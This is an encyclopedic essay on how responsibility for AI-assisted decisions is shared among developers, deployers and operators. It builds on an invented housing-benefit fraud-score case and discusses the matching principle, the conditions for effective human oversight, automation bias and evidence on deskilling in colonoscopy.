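# Dividing responsibility between people and AI decision systems: ability, authority and responsibility

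## The parties to an AI-assisted decision and the senses of responsibility

Responsibility for AI-assisted decisions, a topic in moral philosophy, law and the engineering of automated systems, concerns who should answer for a harm when an AI decision system contributed to it. Such a system recommends, selects or carries out a decision about a case, with or without a person's approval. Under the matching principle, a rule from the study of automation, nobody should have more responsibility than their authority allows, or more authority than their ability supports. To apply this rule, we must first specify which party and which sense of "responsibility" we mean, because a single decision usually has several parties and the word has several meanings.

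Most of this discussion uses an invented case. A caseworker in a city's housing-benefit office opens a claim, and his screen shows a fraud-risk score of 87 out of 100 next to the claimant's papers. He must approve or refuse the claim. The office's guidance tells caseworkers to refuse any claim above 80 unless they can write down a reason not to. He finds none, so he refuses. The claim was honest, and the claimant loses her flat. Her score was high because she had moved house four times in two years, and the model counts frequent moves as a sign of fraud.

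The firm that designed and built the scoring software is the developer (called the "provider" in European Union law). The benefit office is the deployer. It put the software to use, wrote the guidance and sets the number of claims a caseworker has to clear in a day. The caseworker is the operator, the person who works with the output and can accept or reject it. The claimant is the person the decision is about. This office has no user, meaning someone who uses a system for their own purposes. The owner of a car that can steer itself is a user, and she is also the operator while watching the road is her job.

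"Developer" and "deployer" name organisations, which are made up of many people. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of actor: the AI-based system, individual humans, and institutions. The individuals include data scientists, safety engineers, public officials and managers, and the institutions include the regulators and certification bodies that allow a system onto the market. So a complaint that "the office" wronged the claimant does not specify who in the office did what.

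The caseworker's share of responsibility depends partly on how the office uses the software. In the case described, the software advises, and nothing happens to the claim until he acts. The office could instead have the software refuse every claim above 80 at midnight unless a caseworker stops it, or have it act alone and send the refusal letter before any employee has seen the file. Something close to this last arrangement is already in use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, last revised 2023), a number of countries largely leave it to computer systems to issue decisions on student loans, social benefits, speeding tickets and tax returns, and the officials whom citizens still meet have little opportunity to question or change the result.

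Engineers sort these arrangements more finely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding how far to automate each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can set each function anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. In the benefit office, the software may fetch the address records (acquisition) and compute the score (analysis), while the caseworker chooses and a clerk posts the letter. Another office might leave all the fetching and reading to staff and automate only the letter. A human makes the decision in both offices, but the caseworker in the first sees the claimant almost entirely through the software. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with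 Automation*, ask whether a person who gets all their information about an event through the system should answer for acting on it.

### Four senses of "responsible"

That question is difficult partly because the word "responsible" has several meanings. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* retells a story that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to show this. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. The word refers first to a duty, then to a cause, and then to a state of mind, and a reader hardly notices the change.

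Hart published his classification of these meanings in 1967. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, compares it with the work of Joel Feinberg, who independently compiled a list of ten or eleven senses. Gardner accepts that English has all of Feinberg's nuances but thinks only Hart's four or five senses matter philosophically. Porter and colleagues adapt Hart's list to AI and use four senses. They take for granted the sense the captain's doctors meant, the mental capacity to understand and govern one's own conduct, because the people who build and run AI systems normally have it. The four are role responsibility (the duties that come with a position), causal responsibility (having contributed to the outcome), liability (owing compensation or a penalty under the law) and moral responsibility (being an appropriate target of blame or praise).

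In the benefit office, each sense of responsibility can fall on a different party. The caseworker has role responsibility for examining the claim because that is his job. The developer has a duty to test the model, and the office has a duty to train its staff.

Causal responsibility is much broader. Porter and colleagues recommend a test from legal theory under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The model counts house moves, the guidance calls for refusal above 80, and the caseworker follows the guidance. Together these suffice for the refusal, but if any one were missing, the others would not, so each is a cause. The test is deliberately broad. It counts omissions and even software as causes, and it does not rank causes by importance. An investigator trying to prevent another wrong refusal would probably start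 with the developer's model, but would be choosing what to fix rather than ranking the causes.

Liability may fall on neither the caseworker nor the developer. If the law of this country makes a public office compensate people for its employees' mistakes, the office pays even when the caseworker entered the decision.

The example needs one more fact to illustrate moral responsibility. The developer had written to the office to warn that scores run too high for people who move often, but a manager read the letter and kept it from the caseworkers because refusals save money. Although the manager never saw this claim and had no duty to examine it, most people would blame her before they blamed the caseworker.

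Porter and colleagues insist on distinguishing the senses of responsibility because they worry that people will infer blame from causation or role alone. People may blame the person nearest to the harm, typically the human who was supposed to catch the system's error, or blame someone simply for having had the duty. On their analysis, a causal connection is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility (with a complication where the law makes one party answer for another's acts), but neither a causal connection nor a role is sufficient. Punishing somebody who meets only those conditions is scapegoating. Porter and colleagues also object to the advice in an NHS England document on investigating patient-safety incidents that investigators should not use the word "cause" at all, because of its association with blame. They reply that without talk of causes nobody will understand how the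 injury came about. This seems right, and the distinction between causing harm and being to blame for it makes the ban unnecessary.

The senses also differ in when they apply. Role responsibility exists beforehand, and the office can write it into a job description before the first claim arrives. Liability and blame arise after something has happened. Role responsibility and later liability or blame can fall on different people, even within a single post. For example, a new head of the office may have to answer publicly for software that her predecessor bought. Causal responsibility can be assessed before or after the event. Douer and Meyer distinguish retrospective responsibility, which is how much a person's action contributed to one known outcome, from prospective responsibility, which is how much the person contributes on average over all the cases that are likely to come up. A designer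 needs the prospective measure, while the claimant and her lawyer want the retrospective one for her case.

Gardner, following J. R. Lucas, thinks Hart and Feinberg cared too much about blame. He argues that the other senses of responsibility rest on what he calls basic responsibility, the ability to explain oneself as a rational being by offering a justification or an excuse. The claimant may well want, first of all, an answer to "why did you refuse me?" The caseworker can say that the score was 87 and that he followed the guidance in refusing her. This explains his own conduct, but he cannot tell her why the score was 87, which is what she wants to know.

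### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Rudy-Hiller, 2022) describes them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The first is that the person had an adequate degree of control over the action. The second is knowledge, roughly that the person was aware, or should have been, of what they were doing and what might come of it. The Stanford entry on computing lists three conditions: a causal connection with some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The two lists largely cover the same ground, since causal influence and freedom both fit under control.

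The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses an example to show why causing an outcome is not enough for blame. Someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They clearly caused it, but they may not be to blame. The caseworker is in much the same position if nobody told him that the score is unreliable for people who move a lot.

Control comes in degrees, and automation tends to reduce the control of people lower in the hierarchy. Work on public administration by Bovens and Zouridis (2002), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, found that responsibility for decisions had moved from "street-level" officials, who once judged individual cases, to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into algorithms. It is no longer reasonable to blame an official for an outcome once he can't change it.

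Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. In his example, Jones decides on an action for his own reasons, while Black stands by, ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Similarly, suppose a benefit office's software silently reverses any approval of a claim scoring above 80, and a caseworker refuses such a claim because he dislikes the claimant. The claim would have been refused either way, but on Frankfurt's view the caseworker is responsible because he acted for his own reason. Critics answer that Black needs some sign of what Jones will do, and if that sign guarantees the action, those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not grant that Jones is responsible. The dispute is unresolved, but it at least gives reason not to assume that a caseworker is blameless just because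 the system would have overridden him.

Of the conditions for responsibility, knowledge is the one that scoring systems most obviously make harder to meet. Judges in several American states have used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants and reported that they matched actual reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. The Stanford entry on computing does not settle whether that finding was correct, but notes that the investigation also showed that the judges did not fully understand how the probabilities were produced, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. In an earlier case, from the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. One operator later testified that she had become used to the machine's many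 cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she did not notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient.

On the usual view, ignorance of that sort excuses a person unless it is his own fault, but philosophers disagree about when it is. Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy hold that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while knowing it was wrong. If the caseworker had skipped a training session on the score, they would blame him for the refusal only if he knew at the time that he ought not to skip it. William FitzPatrick and others hold that ignorance is also blameworthy if one could reasonably have expected the person to avoid it, particularly if his own carelessness produced it. The stricter view would excuse many people who work with opaque systems, since hardly anybody knowingly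 does wrong by failing to ask how a number is computed. FitzPatrick's standard looks more workable for offices and hospitals, but it leaves open what one can reasonably expect of an operator, which depends on the time, training and information that the deployer provided.

Many people contributed to the Therac-25 accidents. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, listed software errors, inadequate testing, poor interface design, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when somebody should answer for a harm but no person meets the conditions for responsibility.

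### Whether the system itself can be responsible

Most accounts reject holding the AI system itself responsible as a way to fill such a gap. AI systems are not legal persons, so they can have no legal duties or liability. According to Porter and colleagues, the standard position among legal scholars is that this should not change for current and near-term systems. The usual moral argument is that machines lack something that moral agency requires, although writers disagree about what. Candidates include sentience, consciousness, understanding, and the capacity to act from reasons of one's own. Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro add that machines cannot be punished because they cannot suffer. Better performance alone does not show that a system can suffer, but more capable systems do give some reason to doubt the claim that computers do not understand the information they process.

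A minority disagrees. Daniel Dennett argued that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be morally responsible. John Sullins argued that a robot would be a full moral agent if it acted without direct control, behaved as if it had intentions, and appeared to understand the duties of its role as a human nurse does.

Porter and colleagues acknowledge a consistency problem in the majority view. Companies and governments have no consciousness of their own either, yet people blame them all the time. If lacking a mind rules out blaming the scoring software, it would seem to rule out blaming the benefit office too. Porter and colleagues answer that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members, who can choose and understand. Blaming the office then means blaming some combination of the manager who hid the letter and the people who wrote the guidance. Software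 has no members to blame in this way. Porter and colleagues conclude that nobody can transfer a moral duty to an AI system, and that people and firms may find it convenient to talk as though they had.

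## The principle that responsibility should not exceed authority, nor authority exceed ability

If people have to carry all of the responsibility for what an AI system does, the next question is how much each of them can fairly carry. The matching principle puts an upper limit on it:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

In the benefit office, the principle means the caseworker should answer only for decisions he is allowed to make, and the office should let him make only those he has the skill, information and time to make well. If a supervisor overturns every approval of a claim above 80, the caseworker answers for refusals he has no power to prevent, so his responsibility exceeds his authority. If he may approve any claim but gets ninety seconds for each file, his authority exceeds his ability.

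### From management theory to the control room

Part of the principle predates computers. In 1916 Henri Fayol, a French mining executive, put authority and responsibility together among his general principles of management, and held that responsibility arises wherever somebody exercises authority. In the 1940s Lyndall Urwick, a British writer on management, made this into a rule that the authority and responsibility of a post in an organisation should correspond, though the rule did not yet include ability.

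Accident researchers approached the same problem from the worker's side. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they think necessary, and others can fault them afterwards whatever they do.

One case comes from Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear power plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures, and this plant's managers ordered staff to follow them to the letter. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and unforeseen situations came up. Technicians were in the wrong if they departed from a procedure, even a bad one, but also if they followed a bad procedure, because the job came out badly. Licensed staff risked personal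 fines for errors, and asking for formal permission to deviate took so long that output suffered. The workers ended up running a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

The other case concerns expert systems, an early kind of diagnostic program that asked the operator a series of questions and then produced a solution. The program controlled the problem-solving and the operator fed it data, but the operator was still responsible for the diagnosis. The output was officially only advice, but that did not help him. He would be wrong if he rejected a correct solution, accepted a bad one, or rightly distrusted the program but then failed to solve the problem himself. A caseworker looking at a score of 87 can go wrong in the same three ways.

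According to *Behind Human Error*, limited but consistent research has found that organisations that split authority from responsibility cope badly with surprises outside their planned routines. The book also reports that people who take advice from one another tend to pass authority and responsibility along together. In 1991, Charles Billings based his human-centred approach to automation on the premise that people who remain responsible for safe operation must keep effective authority.

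An operator can lack knowledge as well as authority. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, describes a private jet with a fault in its pitch control, the system that raises and lowers the nose. During a descent the jet went into severe oscillations, which killed seven passengers who were not wearing seatbelts. The pilots faced criminal charges because they had disregarded a warning light, which had been on for about four months, and had not switched on the seatbelt sign. Slowing to below 260 knots would have avoided the oscillations. The pilots presumably had the authority to slow down, but they did not know they needed to, because no manual or checklist mentioned it. Their problem with the seatbelts was closer to a lack of authority, since the passenger in such a jet is usually the pilots' employer.

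Dekker thinks blaming people in this position depends on an "illusion of omnipotence", the belief that they can choose whether to make an error. Professionals often share this illusion about themselves. They are proud of carrying responsibility for the outcome, and they assume they have as much power over it.

### Adding ability

Frank Flemisch and a group of engineers working on automated cars added ability to the rule in 2012. They cited Woods and Cook's *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error* (2002) and Dekker's *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002) for the double bind between responsibility and authority.

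Flemisch's group start by defining control as influencing a situation so that it develops, or stays, the way the controlling party prefers. Control usually requires a loop of perceiving the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. A driver who looks down at her phone interrupts this loop, even though she is still steering.

They define the other terms in relation to this loop. Ability is having the means or skill to perceive, choose an adequate action and act, including resources such as time, tools and staff. Authority is what a party may or may not do. It covers both exercising a certain share of control and changing how the parties share control, and the designer normally fixes it in advance. People assign responsibility beforehand to motivate certain actions, and assess it afterwards when deciding who was to blame. This definition combines role responsibility and blame in one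 concept.

A party with the ability and authority to exercise control still has to act, and a sense of responsibility may move it to do so. Flemisch's group therefore state the rule in terms of shares of control: a party should not be responsible for a larger share than it is both permitted and able to exercise. It does no harm if authority exceeds responsibility, or if ability exceeds authority. For example, a caseworker who would be good at interviewing landlords does not need permission to interview them.

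The group also devised a diagram for checking whether a design follows the rule. Its horizontal scale runs from full human control to full machine control, with shared control in between. A bar above the scale marks the divisions of control that the human can handle, and a bar below marks those that the machine can handle.

In the group's first example, the human can cope with any division, but the machine needs at least 20% human control. The workable divisions range from fully manual operation to 80% machine control. In the second example, a difficult driving environment, the human needs a good deal of help, and the machine's share must be between 60% and 80%. These percentages illustrate the method and do not come from measurements.

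Authority is marked on the same scale. Designers usually permit only a few narrow ranges of the possible divisions of control, and these are the levels of automation a driver can select. Other marks show who may move the system between ranges, how much control each party actually has, and where the responsibility lies. A designer can then see at a glance whether she has permitted a division of control that one party cannot handle, or whether the operator's responsibility has stayed large while his control has shrunk. The group's example of an extreme violation is automation that does the whole task while the human keeps all the responsibility.

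Flemisch's group knowingly accepted one violation of this principle in their test car. Because of a legal requirement, the driver could override the automation even in an emergency that developed too fast for him to handle.

*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version of the scheme that adds autonomy and accountability. In this version, a person needs enough autonomy, ability and authority before others can make them accountable. When outside influences on a situation are too strong, it no longer makes sense to say that the person controls it, although they may still have some influence. A caseworker who loses his bonus for every approval above 80 is arguably in that position, even if the guidance formally leaves the choice to him.

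### The rule for AI systems

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) extended the rule from vehicles and machinery to AI in general. Meaningful human control is the idea, from the debate about autonomous weapons, that people should remain in control of such systems and therefore morally responsible for what the systems do. Philosophers had already worked out general conditions for it, but engineers could do little with them. The group, which included engineers, philosophers and designers, proposed four properties that developers could build for. The third is that people should have enough ability and authority over the system to act on their responsibility. The group developed the properties through structured brainstorming and supported them with argument rather than experiments.

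According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, both people and AI systems can have ability and authority, but only humans can have responsibility. When a system can screen job applicants and has the authority to reject them, somebody has to trace that ability and authority back to the responsibilities of particular people, such as the engineers, managers and users. The benefit office would therefore be unable to give the software authority to refuse claims without naming the person who answers for that authority.

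Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also insist that having final authority on paper is not enough. A driver may have the right to overrule a self-driving car but have lost track of the traffic, or lost some of her skill because she so rarely drives. A manager may have the last word on whom to hire but simply sign whatever list the system produces. In both cases the person has authority without the ability to use it. Even a competent person may lack that ability. An employer who receives the assessments only after the selection is over cannot control it, and a driver cannot steer away from danger if the car alerts her at the last second. They therefore want designers to look beyond the interface to training, oversight procedures and policy, since these also determine what people can and may do.

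### The argument for the rule

Three premises support the rule:

1. It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they had no means of affecting.
2. It is dangerous to give people authority over decisions that they lack the ability to make well.
3. The point of giving people responsibility in advance is to get them to act, and it cannot do this if they have no authority to act.

The first premise is the familiar control condition for blame. People may be unable to affect an outcome because they lack permission or because they lack skill, so this premise limits their responsibility to what they have both the authority and the ability to do. It gives no reason to limit their authority to what they are able to do. If the office lets an untrained caseworker decide complicated claims and never blames him for the results, it treats him fairly, but the claimants still suffer.

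The second premise, that authority should not exceed ability, is needed to protect the claimants. It concerns safety rather than fairness. Its weakness is that taking authority away from someone helps only if the authority then goes to someone better. Suppose the office notices that ninety seconds is too short to judge a file and removes the caseworker's power to approve claims above 80. This brings his authority down to his ability, but it leaves the decision to the software, which was wrong about the claimant in the first place. Giving him ten minutes instead would also have satisfied the premise. The premise doesn't determine which remedy to choose, so the office has to consider separately which would lead to better decisions.

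The third premise, that role responsibility without authority cannot motivate people to do what is needed, is too strong. The staff of the nuclear plant had responsibility without authority, and it motivated them to bend the rules in secret to get the work done. A more accurate version would be that such responsibility cannot motivate people to openly do what is needed. It may push them towards unauthorised workarounds, or towards defensive behaviour such as refusing every doubtful claim because the guidance would justify the refusal. This is still a reason not to give people such responsibility, since management cannot correct a procedure if staff hide that they are not following it.

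All three premises support only upper limits. An organisation could satisfy the inequality by making nobody responsible for anything, since zero responsibility never exceeds anyone's authority. The rule can therefore show that the caseworker has too much responsibility, but not that the manager who hid the developer's letter has too little.

That requires the converse claim that power creates responsibility. Fayol's principle was already close to this claim. Flemisch's group cautiously claimed that having enough ability and authority sometimes brings responsibility. Their example is a person who could have helped someone in danger, did not, and has to answer for it afterwards. The "sometimes" is important because many people are free and able to do something about any given harm, and they can't all have a duty to. The claim is much more convincing when the person has a relevant role and knows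 about the danger. The manager met both conditions, since she could have changed the guidance or passed on the warning, and the letter had told her why she should.

### Objections and replies

Flemisch's group observe that when a less experienced co-pilot causes an accident, people usually hold the captain responsible as well, although she was not the one flying. This is compatible with the rule. The captain has authority because she may take over the controls at any time, and she exercises it by letting the co-pilot fly. She also has the ability, because the group's definition of ability includes the people at one's disposal.

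The reply is weaker when the supervisor's power is only nominal. A team leader who signs off four hundred refusals a day has something like the captain's authority on paper, but she cannot read the files. Some would say she must still answer for her team, as a minister answers for a department. This seems right if it means explaining what happened and helping to put it right, which is close to what Gardner calls basic responsibility. It does not follow that she is to blame for a wrong refusal she had no time to check, unless she had the authority to change her workload.

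A drunk driver seems to be a clearer counterexample. By the time he hits somebody, he has very little ability to see the road or steer, yet almost nobody excuses him. Flemisch and colleagues answer with the idea of guidance control, which they take from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On this view, a person can be responsible for an outcome he could not avoid at the time if he could have prevented it earlier. The driver chose to drink knowing he would have to drive. The rule should therefore compare his responsibility with the authority and ability he had when he made that choice.

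This is a good reply, but without some restriction it would make nearly everyone involved in an accident responsible, because nearly everyone made some earlier choice that helped cause it. The caseworker chose to take the job. But she had no reason to expect that working in the housing-benefit office would lead to an honest claimant losing her flat, while the driver could easily foresee what drinking might lead to. So the knowledge condition must also apply at the time of the earlier choice.

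The people who design a system or write its rules also exercise control in advance, which Flemisch and colleagues count as indirect control. They add that its effects become harder to predict as time passes and systems become more complex, until most people would no longer call it control. This makes it hard to assign all the leftover responsibility to the developer. An engineer who trained a model for one city may have had no way to foresee how an office elsewhere would use it three years later. She has a weaker excuse if her firm sold the model to that office and knew how the office would use it.

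If "responsibility" includes liability, strict liability seems to directly violate the rule. Under strict liability, a party must pay for a harm even if it was not at fault, so a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect despite having taken reasonable care. The most plausible reply is to restrict the rule to duties and blame. The law can make a firm pay because it can bear the cost better than the victim can, without implying that the firm did anything wrong.

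With this restriction, a court cannot use the rule to decide who should pay. But the reasoning behind the third premise still applies to some extent. If the purpose of making a party pay is to encourage safer products, it makes sense to choose one with the authority to change them. Making the caseworker liable for the model's errors would worry him a great deal without improving the model.

More basically, the rule may not make sense at all, because an inequality compares quantities and it is hard to see what unit responsibility, authority and ability could share. Flemisch's group use shares of control as the unit, but they concede that people rarely assign responsibility in advance as a number. People normally assign it in words, saying for example that the developer answers for the system behaving correctly by the standards of the day and the operator answers for using it as the manual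 describes. Percentages tend to appear afterwards, when a court divides a penalty.

The rule can also be applied without numbers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also state it in terms of tasks: a party should be responsible only for tasks it has the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks it is able to perform. This can be read as a comparison of lists. Everything the caseworker is responsible for should be on the list of things he may do, and everything on that list should be something he can do. If the office holds him responsible for catching scores that are too high because of house moves, somebody can check whether he may set such a score aside and whether anyone has told him about the problem. This requires no common unit for responsibility, authority and ability. The entries must be specific, because ability depends on circumstances. For example, a caseworker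 who can check an address history with ten minutes and a phone may be unable to do it in ninety seconds.

Someone still has to judge what a person was able to do, and after an accident people tend to overestimate it. In his 2002 article, Dekker discusses an airliner that flew into a mountainside near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. It had turned towards the mountains, and the manufacturer later listed the cockpit displays that would have shown the crew the turn. Dekker objects that data can be physically available without a busy crew being able to observe it. An investigator in the benefit office could make the same mistake by pointing out that the claimant's four addresses were on the caseworker's screen. The addresses were there, but the caseworker had no reason to think they explained the score. To apply the rule fairly, the investigator has to ask what the caseworker could have noticed and done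 at the time, with his workload and without knowing how the case would end.

### An illustration with numbers

Shares of control still help show what the rule implies when a machine does most of the work. Suppose an AI system holds 80% of the control over a task while it runs, and the operator holds 20% and has no authority to change this division. Under the rule, the operator can carry at most 20% of the responsibility. The machine carries none, so if the shares have to add up to 100%, at least 80% must go to people who exercised authority earlier, such as the engineers who built the model and the manager who decided how to use it.

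The same limits apply to those people. Suppose they can bear 60% of the responsibility between them, given what they could foresee and were free to decide. Nobody is then responsible for the remaining 20%. Adding it to the operator's share because he was closest to the harm would give him 40%, twice what the rule allows.

The result would change if the operator could take over completely whenever he wanted. His authority would then extend to the whole task, and only a lack of ability could keep his responsibility below 100%. The second half of the rule, that authority should not exceed ability, is therefore important in practice. A deployer can easily expand an operator's authority by giving him a stop button, and can then argue that he was responsible for everything he failed to stop. Whether that is fair depends on whether he could have noticed the problem and reacted in time.

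The assumption that the shares add up to 100% is also questionable. It is reasonable for compensation, because the claimant's loss is a fixed amount and somebody has to bear each part of it. Blame does not obviously work this way. If two managers had read the developer's warning and agreed to hide it, each could be fully to blame even though the other took part. So when the operator can carry only a little of the blame, the rest is not necessarily missing. That depends on whether somebody earlier had the authority to prevent the harm and knew enough to see the need.

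To find such a person, an investigator needs to know who decided what. The fourth property that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose is meant to make this possible by requiring that any consequence of the system's actions can be traced back to the human decisions that led to it. To meet this requirement, the benefit office would need to record who chose 80 as the threshold, who approved the guidance, and what each of them had been told about the model.

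## Ability: what a person must be able to do to oversee an AI system

Under the matching principle, a deployer should give an overseer only as much authority as she can use. This requires knowing what overseeing an AI system involves. The housing-benefit office could easily make the mistake of assuming that a caseworker who can judge a claim can also supervise software that judges claims. Supervising the software also requires him to find the three bad scores among the sixty files he has to clear before lunch.

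### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person is effective at this if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person can have any three of these and lack the fourth.

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a worker sees that a factory robot is about to hit somebody, knows what its stop button is for and presses it in time, but the button is broken and the robot doesn't stop.

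Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it. The caseworker who refused the honest claim lacked only this knowledge. He could have approved the claim, he was alert and he wanted to be fair, but nobody had told him that moving house raises the score.

Self-control means being able to decide on any of the available actions and then carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so dull to supervise that a normal person's mind wanders. A supervisor whose mind has wandered also doesn't know what the vehicles are doing, so she lacks knowledge as well as self-control. A supervisor lacks only self-control if she sees the alarm, knows which button to press and wants to press it, but panics and freezes.

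An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software may have all the power, knowledge and composure the job requires, but use them to override the system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. If a well-meaning overseer is ineffective, she must lack power, knowledge or self-control, and so she isn't morally responsible. A deployer who appoints somebody unable to catch errors therefore can't justly blame that person for missing them. The exception is an overseer who knowingly caused her own inability, as a drunk driver does.

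Intentions are not really part of ability. A caseworker who refuses doubtful claims to protect his bonus is able to approve them, so the office has to change the bonus rather than train him. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one manager has to pick the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. They also warn that requiring an overseer to justify himself may make him more attentive, but if he has to file a report whenever he overrides the system, he may let bad outputs pass. The benefit office created this incentive when it required a written reason for approving any claim above 80.

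A deployer can use the four conditions to decide what to provide, but not to judge whether the oversight works. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise judges it by whether harms become rarer and less severe, and includes the risks that human intervention introduces. On this view, an office has to show that its oversight is effective by checking how many wrong refusals a caseworker stops and how many good decisions he makes worse, rather than by pointing to his training certificate.

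### How automation wears ability down

An overseer who meets all the conditions at first may not meet them a year later. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of industrial processes. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they cannot think how to automate. Typically, the operator has to monitor the process and, when something goes wrong, call a more experienced operator or take over.

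Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator moves the output smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only monitors may become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual.

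People who monitor for rare events also tend to miss more of them as time goes on, and with a reliable system it is even rational to check less. If 97 scores out of 100 are right, a caseworker with other work waiting gains little from checking each one. He skips a check, nothing bad seems to happen, and he skips more. Sterz and colleagues call this "learned carelessness", a term they take from the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey. The apparent lack of harm is particularly misleading in a benefit office, because the caseworker may never hear what became of the people he refused.

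Even an operator who looks at every case may not judge it independently. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of seeking out and weighing the information oneself. A judge who sees a defendant's high risk score will more readily notice the facts that fit it. Similarly, four addresses in two years look more suspicious next to a score of 87. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case for some time before they decide partly counters this effect, although people then like the system less. It also uses some of the time the software was supposed to save. People also make the opposite mistake of overriding accurate outputs, because they trust the system too little or overestimate their own judgment.

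Evidence that people lose skill because AI leaves them with less practice is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the adenoma detection rate in these colonoscopies with the rate in the three months before the software was introduced. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth.

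The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Several things make this result less certain. Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI or not, and the two groups of patients differed. The number of examinations, including those with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more people from their waiting lists. Rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start, which could be regression to the mean. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent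 inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

Even if the drop is real, it may not be a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues try to rule out other changes over time by arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period. That argument also makes it doubtful that the doctors lost a skill they had practised for decades. Reduced attention or effort seems at least as likely, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. The distinction matters to a deployer because regular practice without the software would help to preserve a skill but might do little for motivation.

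A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference well within chance. The seven inexperienced doctors showed no significant lasting change either, but some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. The trial also used a different AI product and measure from the Polish study.

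There is also weak evidence of the reverse effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors. Overall, it is plausible, but far from established, that AI erodes skill in colonoscopy.

### Catching errors as signal detection

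An overseer's task is to tell the system's wrong outputs from its right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, how readily she calls an output wrong.

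Two rates determine both quantities. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that she flags. The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. An overseer who flags right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however many she flags.

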